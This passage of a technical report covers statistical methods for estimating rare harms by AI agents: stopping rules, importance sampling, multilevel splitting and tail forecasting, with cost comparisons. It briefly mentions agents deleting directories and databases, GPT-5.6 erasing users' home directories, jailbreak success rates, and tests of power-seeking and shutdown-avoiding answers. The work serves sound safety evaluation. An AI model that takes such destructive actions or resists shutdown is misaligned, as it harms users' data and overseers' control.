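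In a near miss, the agent almost causes harm. It may try to delete a directory and fail because it lacks permission, or connect to a production database and change nothing. These runs score as harmless, but they may show which apparently safe scenarios deserve a follow-up.

Suppose 30 of the 995 scenarios without harm had a near miss, and four of the five remaining hazardous scenarios are among those 30. If the evaluator puts these 30 in a third group and applies Neyman's rule, the second phase needs about 63% fewer runs for the same precision. The reduction comes from moving most of the hidden harm from the large group to a small one.

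Warning signs need testing before anyone relies on them. *SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts violations from what data an agent has accessed, what capabilities it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It found sharp "points of no return" in some types of task but not in others. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), language models read the early steps of 1,000 runs in which harmless-looking actions prepared for an unethical one. The models were poor at detecting the risk, and reasoning before answering made them worse at it.

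An agent may also give no warning before it causes harm. In most of the harms that Wang and colleagues could explain, the agent was following the task or had never seen the hazard, so it had no reason to hesitate. Recording what an agent's commands could have affected is therefore better than looking for signs of doubt in its reasoning.

The absence of near misses is even harder to interpret. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start an agent at successive milestones of a dangerous task. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure would send it back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports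 that claim for only ten attempts. Agents often keep their progress, since a password found early in a session remains available later. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, which the test can't check.

### Searching near a harmful scenario

After finding one harmful scenario, an evaluator can test variations of it. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, formalized this idea for surveying things that occur in patches, such as rare animals or mineral deposits. The surveyor first samples places at random. Whenever a place contains the target, the surveyor adds its neighbors to the sample and continues outward until reaching empty places. In Thompson's example, an initial sample of 10 squares from a region of 400 grows to 45.

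For agents, the neighbors might be scenarios with the same hazard but a different framework, database or request. Testing them can show how far a problem extends and whether a repair works throughout the scenario family. As in other two-phase designs, a plain average of all the results can be biased, because the search adds scenarios where harm is common. One of Thompson's corrections replaces each initial result with the average for its connected patch, and counts the empty places at the edge only if they were in the initial sample.

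Even with a correction, searching nearby is unlikely to improve the estimate of a yes-or-no harm rate. When Thompson counted objects in a few tight clusters, the variance was 64% to 93% lower than for a simple random sample of the same expected size. But when he scored the squares of the first map only as occupied or empty, the variance was at least 72% higher with an initial sample of ten squares. The better of two estimators matched simple random sampling only when the initial sample reached 50 squares, an eighth of the region. An evaluator sampling from a very large pool of scenarios will never cover that much of it. Searching nearby could help more if the evaluator measures the amount of damage, which can vary greatly between neighboring scenarios.

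Panahbehagh, Parvardeh and Mohammadi (2018), in *Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling*, point out that the surveyor can't control the final sample size and may struggle to define neighbors. Salehi and Smith (2005), in *Two-stage sequential sampling*, avoid defining neighbors by sampling within fixed groups. For agents, this would mean testing a few scenarios from each selected family and adding more from any family where the agent does harm. Salehi and Smith found their design more efficient than conventional sampling in nearly all cases for yes-or-no outcomes, but it also needs its own estimator.

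### Stopping rules for repeated checks

An evaluator who watches results arrive will be tempted to stop as soon as they look good. Suppose an agent's true harm rate is 1%. About 5% of the time, a test of 299 runs would produce no harmful runs and wrongly put the rate below 1%. If one run does harm, the evaluator might extend the test to 473 runs, and if a second does, to 628. Each of these test lengths gives a valid 95% bound when fixed in advance, but extending the test this way raises the agent's chance of passing to 9.3%.

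If the evaluator plans only a few checks, they can divide the permitted error among them. With three checks and a total error of 5%, each gets 1.67%, and the first check requires 408 harm-free runs.

An evaluator who wants to check the results an unlimited number of times during testing needs a confidence sequence. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates game-playing agents, defines this as a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. Some confidence sequences are far too wide for rare harms. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops testing once the whole interval is above or below a chosen threshold. This rule is sensible, but the interval is equally wide whether the observed rate is 0% or 50%. By the paper's formula, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 32,300 harm-free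 runs.

A method based on betting needs far fewer runs. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on each run that the harm rate is below a threshold ε. A harm-free run multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λε, and a harmful run multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − ε), where λ is the size of the bet, chosen beforehand. If the true rate is ε or higher, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every run, stop when the money reaches $20, and conclude that the rate is below ε.

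| Rule for showing a rate below 1% | Runs needed, no harm | Runs needed, one harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs fixed in advance | 299 | 473 |
| Betting, λ = 1 | 302 | 765 |
| Betting, λ = 0.8 | 376 | 575 |
| Betting, λ = 0.5 | 601 | 739 |

A bet of 0.8 is a reasonable compromise, since it requires 77 extra runs when no run is harmful and 102 when one is. Each run in the sequence must come from a newly drawn scenario. Follow-up runs of old scenarios don't count, because the evaluator chose them after seeing earlier results.

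*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to bound the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. This suits developers who repair or plan for each failure as they find it. The chance falls as testing uncovers new kinds of failure, so the method combines bets that start at different times. On records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter bounds than a traditional estimate corrected for repeated checks. The bound doesn't measure how often known failures will recur, so a developer whose repairs don't work could have a low bound and a high harm rate.

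Another option is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to decide between two rates. Suppose an evaluator would accept an agent with a harm rate of 0.1% and reject one with a rate of 1%, with about a 5% chance of error in each case. An agent then passes after 326 harm-free runs, or after 581 runs if one is harmful. It fails if a second harmful run occurs within the first 185 runs. An agent with a harm rate of 5% would fail after about 40 runs on average.

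*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that checking whether agents had become less reliable took 78% fewer runs with Wald's test. The saving doesn't extend to showing that harm is rare, because each harm-free run provides little evidence. Wald's test also requires evaluators to fix the stopping rule in advance (*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, 2026), whereas betting methods let them stop at any time.

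### When new scenarios are better

An evaluator looking for more hazards can rerun apparently safe scenarios or build new ones. The first run of a new scenario does harm with probability μ. A second run of a scenario that was harmless the first time does harm with a probability of about (1 − r)μ, because the first run has already exposed some of the hazards. Rerunning finds more harmful scenarios per dollar only if

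c_s/c_r > r/(1 − r)

where c_s is the cost of building a scenario and c_r the cost of a run. At an r of 0.5, a scenario must cost more than one run, and at 0.9 it must cost more than nine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 easily meets this condition, since a rebuilt incident costs as much as 63 runs. In the concentrated pool, it would be worth running each apparently safe scenario about six times before building new ones. At $14 per episode, a scenario costs only 0.16 runs, and new scenarios are better for any r between 0.2 and 0.9.

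A good ranking can change whether it is better to rerun scenarios or build new ones. If the highest-ranked scenarios contained 2.5 times their share of the remaining harm, a second run of one of them would do harm with probability 2.5(1 − r)μ. At an r of 0.5 this is 1.25μ, so rerunning those scenarios would be better even if new ones cost nothing to build. At an r of 0.9 it is only 0.25μ, so rerunning would be better only if building a new scenario cost more than three runs.

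Rerunning scenarios in which the agent has already caused harm finds no new harmful scenarios. Twenty reruns of each of five harmful scenarios cost $3.60 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, less than the cost of two new scenarios. At $14 per episode, the same 100 reruns cost $1,400, enough to build 86 new scenarios and run each once. The reruns would measure each scenario's harm probability to within about 11 percentage points, but that precision is rarely worth $1,400. At that price per episode, five reruns of one harmful scenario cost $70 and usually show whether the harm was a fluke or happens nearly every time.

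## Estimating very low harm probabilities without brute repetition

If an agent does harm in one of every 10,000 runs of a scenario, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs of that scenario for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can estimate such a probability with far fewer runs. They make harm more common in the test, then correct the estimate for this. Extrapolation uses the most dangerous of several hundred scenarios to forecast how dangerous the worst of many thousands would be. These methods work badly when the tested scenarios leave out an important hazard.

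### Sampling from a variant that does harm more often

In importance sampling, the evaluator runs a variant of the model that does harm more often than the original. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the evaluator can calculate how likely each response was under both models. If P(x_j) is the probability of run j under the original, Q(x_j) is its probability under the variant, and y_j is 1 for a harmful run and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k runs of scenario i is

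p_i = (1/k) × Σ y_j × P(x_j)/Q(x_j)

The ratio P(x_j)/Q(x_j) is the run's weight. A harmful run that is 2,000 times as likely under the variant counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful run.

Suppose the original does harm in 0.01% of runs and the variant in 20%, and every harmful run is 2,000 times as likely under the variant. In 500 runs, the variant does harm about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 9% of the true value. Running the original 500 times would produce no harm 95% of the time, and matching that standard error would take about 1.25 million runs of the original.

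In practice the weights vary, which reduces the saving. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. As a fraction of the squared harm probability, it is

(1/k) × [(1 − a)/a + D/a]

Here a is the variant's harm probability, and D is the variance of the harmful runs' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the example, D is zero. If a variant does harm constantly but in ways the original almost never would, a is high and D is very large.

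### When the variant misses a way of causing harm

Suppose the original deletes a directory in 0.004% of runs and overwrites a file in 0.006%, for the same total harm rate of 0.01%. The variant deletes the directory in 20% of runs but overwrites the file in only 0.001%.

In 99.5% of tests with 500 runs, the variant never overwrites the file, and the estimate is about 0.004%, less than half the true probability. In the remaining 0.5%, a single overwritten file gets a weight of 6 and raises the estimate to about 1.2%, or 120 times the true probability. The average estimate across tests is still the correct 0.01%.

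A typical check for unequal weights doesn't reveal this problem, because all 100 or so harmful runs are deletions with the same weight. Yang and colleagues warn that such checks can't detect kinds of harm that never appeared in the sample.

If the variant could never overwrite the file, the estimate would settle at 0.004% however many runs the evaluator made. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing a random tenth of the runs from the original and calculating the weights for the mixture, which also keeps every weight at or below 10. But a set of 500 runs would still have a more than 99% chance of including no overwriting.

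### Results on language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on five small chat models, using the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. They used a single variant of each model for all requests, so adding scenarios didn't require preparing more variants.

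The evidence for these estimates is weaker at the lowest probabilities. The comparison with direct sampling used 10,000 responses per request, which would include no harmful response 37% of the time if the true probability were one in 10,000. It excluded requests for which direct sampling produced no harmful response. Some of the estimates are far below one in 10,000, including one of five in a trillion, and are too low to check with that many responses.

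Later methods reach lower probabilities. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated how often versions of Qwen3-8B write insecure code. They used a series of variants in which failures became steadily more common. Over part of this series, the logarithm of the failure rate followed nearly a straight line, which they extended back to the original. For example, if 12% of runs fail five steps from the original and each step back divides the rate by five, the original's rate is 0.12/5^5, or about 0.004%. They needed to score runs at only one point on the line, because the token probabilities of the failures found there also gave its slope.

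With 1,024 scored runs at that point, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling, including rates as low as a few failures in 100,000 runs. They also estimated rates by reweighting the same runs. In one coding task, none of the failing programs from direct sampling appeared among the variant's failures. Reweighting gave about 1% of the true rate, while extending the line gave 1.3 times the true rate. For another version of the model on the same task, the variant's failures included 90% of those from direct sampling. Reweighting gave 1.3 times the true rate, and extending the line gave five times the true rate. An evaluator can't know this coverage in advance, because measuring it takes the direct sampling that the method is supposed to replace.

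Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained a separate model variant for each event, such as the appearance of a particular word in a short text. For single-word events rarer than one in 10 million, their method, including training, needed on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling. With 128 runs after training, 95% of the estimates for a typical event on the smaller of their two models were within a factor of about 15. But for one event with a probability of about one in 10,000, training took so much computing that the method used more than twice as much as direct sampling.

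### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of harm without a more harmful variant. The evaluator defines stages that lead to harm, estimates the chance of passing from each stage to the next, and multiplies these chances. Suppose an agent connects to the production database in 10% of runs, obtains permission to delete records in 5% of those, and deletes them in 2% of those. The probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.01%.

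The evaluator can restart from saved states to make 1,000 partial runs at each stage. If these runs were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of 28%, and matching that with complete runs would take about 130,000 of them. Restarts from the same state are correlated, so the method actually saves fewer runs than this comparison suggests. It also misses any harm that bypasses the stages, such as a test script wiping the records without asking for permission.

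*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to tiny models with one to four layers. It estimated how often a chosen token would be a model's top prediction, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs leading to the rare token often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting made zero estimates less common, but an existing method that tends to overestimate did better when the scoring penalized underestimates more heavily. An evaluator of destructive actions might reasonably prefer to overestimate.

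Other researchers have adapted the idea to longer outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly moves the budget to partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. *SCARCE* (2026) learns the stages from data and estimates how often jailbreaks succeed against a model across a large population of mostly harmless queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) draws a chain of altered responses that favors unusual ones. When Yang and colleagues tested that method on their own events, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

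### How cheaper runs change the budget

These methods reduce the variance between runs of the same scenario, σ_w², but not the variance between scenarios, σ_b². Even if they gave the exact harm probability of every tested scenario, they would reduce the variance of the estimated average harm rate by a factor of at most 1/ρ, which is also the limit for unlimited repetition.

In the diffuse pool, half of the scenarios lead to harm in 1% of runs. With 1,000 scenarios from this pool, knowing each scenario's exact probability of harm would cut the standard error from 0.22 percentage points to 0.016. In the concentrated pool, where 1% of scenarios lead to harm in half of runs, it would cut the standard error only to 0.16.

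The best number of runs per scenario, k*, is proportional to σ_w. If a method reduced σ_w² by a factor of 20 without raising the cost of a run, k* would fall by a factor of about 4.5. For GPT-5.6-luna at the ρ of 0.76 from the rebuilt incidents, k* would drop from 41 to about nine, and the evaluator should use the freed runs to test more scenarios. A reduction that large is unlikely for those incidents, because many of them caused harm in more than half of runs, and importance sampling helps little when harm is common.

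Estimating each scenario's harm probability precisely doesn't give a much better bound on the average harm rate either. If an evaluator established that each of 100 randomly drawn scenarios had a harm probability below 0.01%, the upper bound that holds however harm is distributed across scenarios would still be about 3%, the same as after one harm-free run of each.

A small change to a scenario can matter more than a precise estimate of the original's risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite. The average over the 25 rewrites is therefore at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the original estimate, which more samples of the original wording would not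 have revealed.

### Forecasting the worst of many scenarios

An operator may also want to know the highest harm probability among all the scenarios an agent will meet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a much smaller test. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the harm probability p_i of each of m scenarios drawn from the same population as those in deployment.
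2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ_i = −ln(−ln p_i), which rises with p_i.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln(S) = aψ + b, where S is the share of scenarios with a higher score. For the jth highest score, S is about j/(m + 1).
4. To forecast the highest score among n scenarios, extend the line to S = 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of exp(−exp(−ψ)).

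The line has some theoretical support. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that is nearly straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume that harm scores belong to this case.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 scenarios, the highest harm probability is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. For simplicity, the table uses a line through these two points instead of one fitted to the ten highest.

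| Number of scenarios | Highest harm probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |

The same line can forecast the share of harm-capable scenarios at a threshold that no tested scenario reached. Here, it predicts that about one scenario in 26,000 has a harm probability above 1%.

The method needs many scenarios, because the ten highest probabilities from 100 scenarios may be a poor guide to the extreme tail. It also needs a precise estimate of each of those ten probabilities. If the evaluator measured the highest probability as 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 scenarios would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. A scenario with no observed harm has no usable score, because ln 0 is undefined.

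Measuring probabilities this low by repetition is expensive. With 10,000 runs per scenario, the most dangerous scenario would produce about ten harmful runs and the tenth most dangerous about one. For 1,000 scenarios, the 10 million runs would cost about $4,200 with GPT-5.6-luna, $360,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and $140 million at $14 per episode. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping scenarios that are unlikely to be among the most dangerous, or using importance sampling.

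### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They mostly avoided repeated sampling by calculating the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

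Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Errors were larger with smaller tests. For forecasts of the highest probability among 10,000 prompts, the average error was 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts and 1.29 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

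They also measured how often Claude 3.5 Haiku included a key piece of harmful information, using 100 or 500 sampled responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the measurement required at least a million responses. These probabilities were also higher than the probability of a single exact answer, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

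A further test used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the instructions that set up the assistant and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points when no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. Evaluators most need a forecast in that situation, because they have not seen a clear failure in the test.

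### When forecasts are too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain the direction of these errors in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Chance alone usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that about one scenario in m exceeds the highest of m scores, but on a logarithmic scale the fraction that exceeds it is smaller on average. Risk therefore appears to grow faster with the number of scenarios than it really does. If the true tail is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low.

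If the test misses a rare kind of scenario with a high probability of harm, the forecast can be far too low. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the work, also describes the forecasts as usually too high, with this exception.

The error can be large. Suppose that one scenario in 10,000 contains a hazard that leads to harm half the time. A test of 1,000 scenarios has a 90% chance of including no such scenario. If the other scenarios gave the results in the last table, the evaluator would forecast a highest harm probability of 2.1% among 100,000 scenarios, but about ten of those would have a probability of 50%. Running the original 1,000 a million times each would only make the wrong forecast more precise. The evaluator would need about 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of including the hazard at least once.

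The forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts that people had sent to chatbots, marked as toxic in the WildChat data set, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast underestimated the highest probability.

One proposal is to train models so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training requires scores for as many tasks as the forecast is meant to cover, including examples of the rare kind, so evaluators still have to find those examples first.

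### What changes with agents

The weight of an agent's run is the product of the probability ratios for every token the agent wrote, so small differences between the original and the variant build up. If each ratio typically differs from 1 by about 10%, independently of the others, 10,000 runs of 50 tokens give about as much precision as 6,100 equally weighted runs. At 500 tokens, the equivalent is about 67 runs. At 1,000 tokens, it is less than one, so a single run can dominate the estimate.

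Yang and colleagues tested texts of at most 50 tokens. Their method held up fairly well in that range, reducing computing by a factor of about 1,750 at 10 tokens and 950 at 50, but an agent may write thousands of tokens in one run. Tool replies don't add to the problem of length if the environment responds to the same action in the same way under both models, because their probabilities then cancel out. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but didn't test it.

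An evaluator could keep the weights stable by using the variant only for a short, risky decision and running the original before and after it. This requires knowing in advance which decision is risky, so it is better for measuring known hazards than for finding new ones.

Importance sampling also requires the token probabilities of both models, including those for any hidden reasoning. Reichherzer and colleagues point out that developers, and anyone auditing a model with public weights, can obtain them. An outside evaluator who can only send requests to a closed model usually can't. Splitting can work without token probabilities if the evaluator can save the agent's state and measure its progress toward harm from its actions. Extrapolation needs only a harm probability for each scenario. However, the shortcut of calculating the probability of one exact answer doesn't work when the harm is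 a deleted database, because an agent can delete it through many sequences of commands.

Scoring mistakes matter more too. In the first importance-sampling example, harmless runs have an average weight of 1.25. If the scorer wrongly flags one harmless run in a sample of 500, the estimate rises by 0.25 percentage points, which is 25 times the true harm probability. A person should therefore check any flagged run with a large weight.

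Running a more harmful agent is itself risky. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during an evaluation. A sandbox can contain the damage, but it may also remove the hazard that the evaluation is meant to measure, as it would have when GPT-5.6 erased users' home directories.

Of these experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum's gridworld comes closest to testing an agent. A small neural network moves across a grid and has to avoid traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually included none of them, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three. Training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. This agent had no language model, tools or files, and the researchers could calculate its expected performance on each layout exactly, which an evaluator can't do for a coding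 agent.

At $14 per episode, 500 runs of one scenario would cost $7,000, even if the weights stayed stable. They would give a good estimate of a single harm probability. Excluding scoring costs, the same money would pay for 430 new scenarios with one run each. If none of them showed harm, the 95% upper bound on the average harm rate would be 0.7%.
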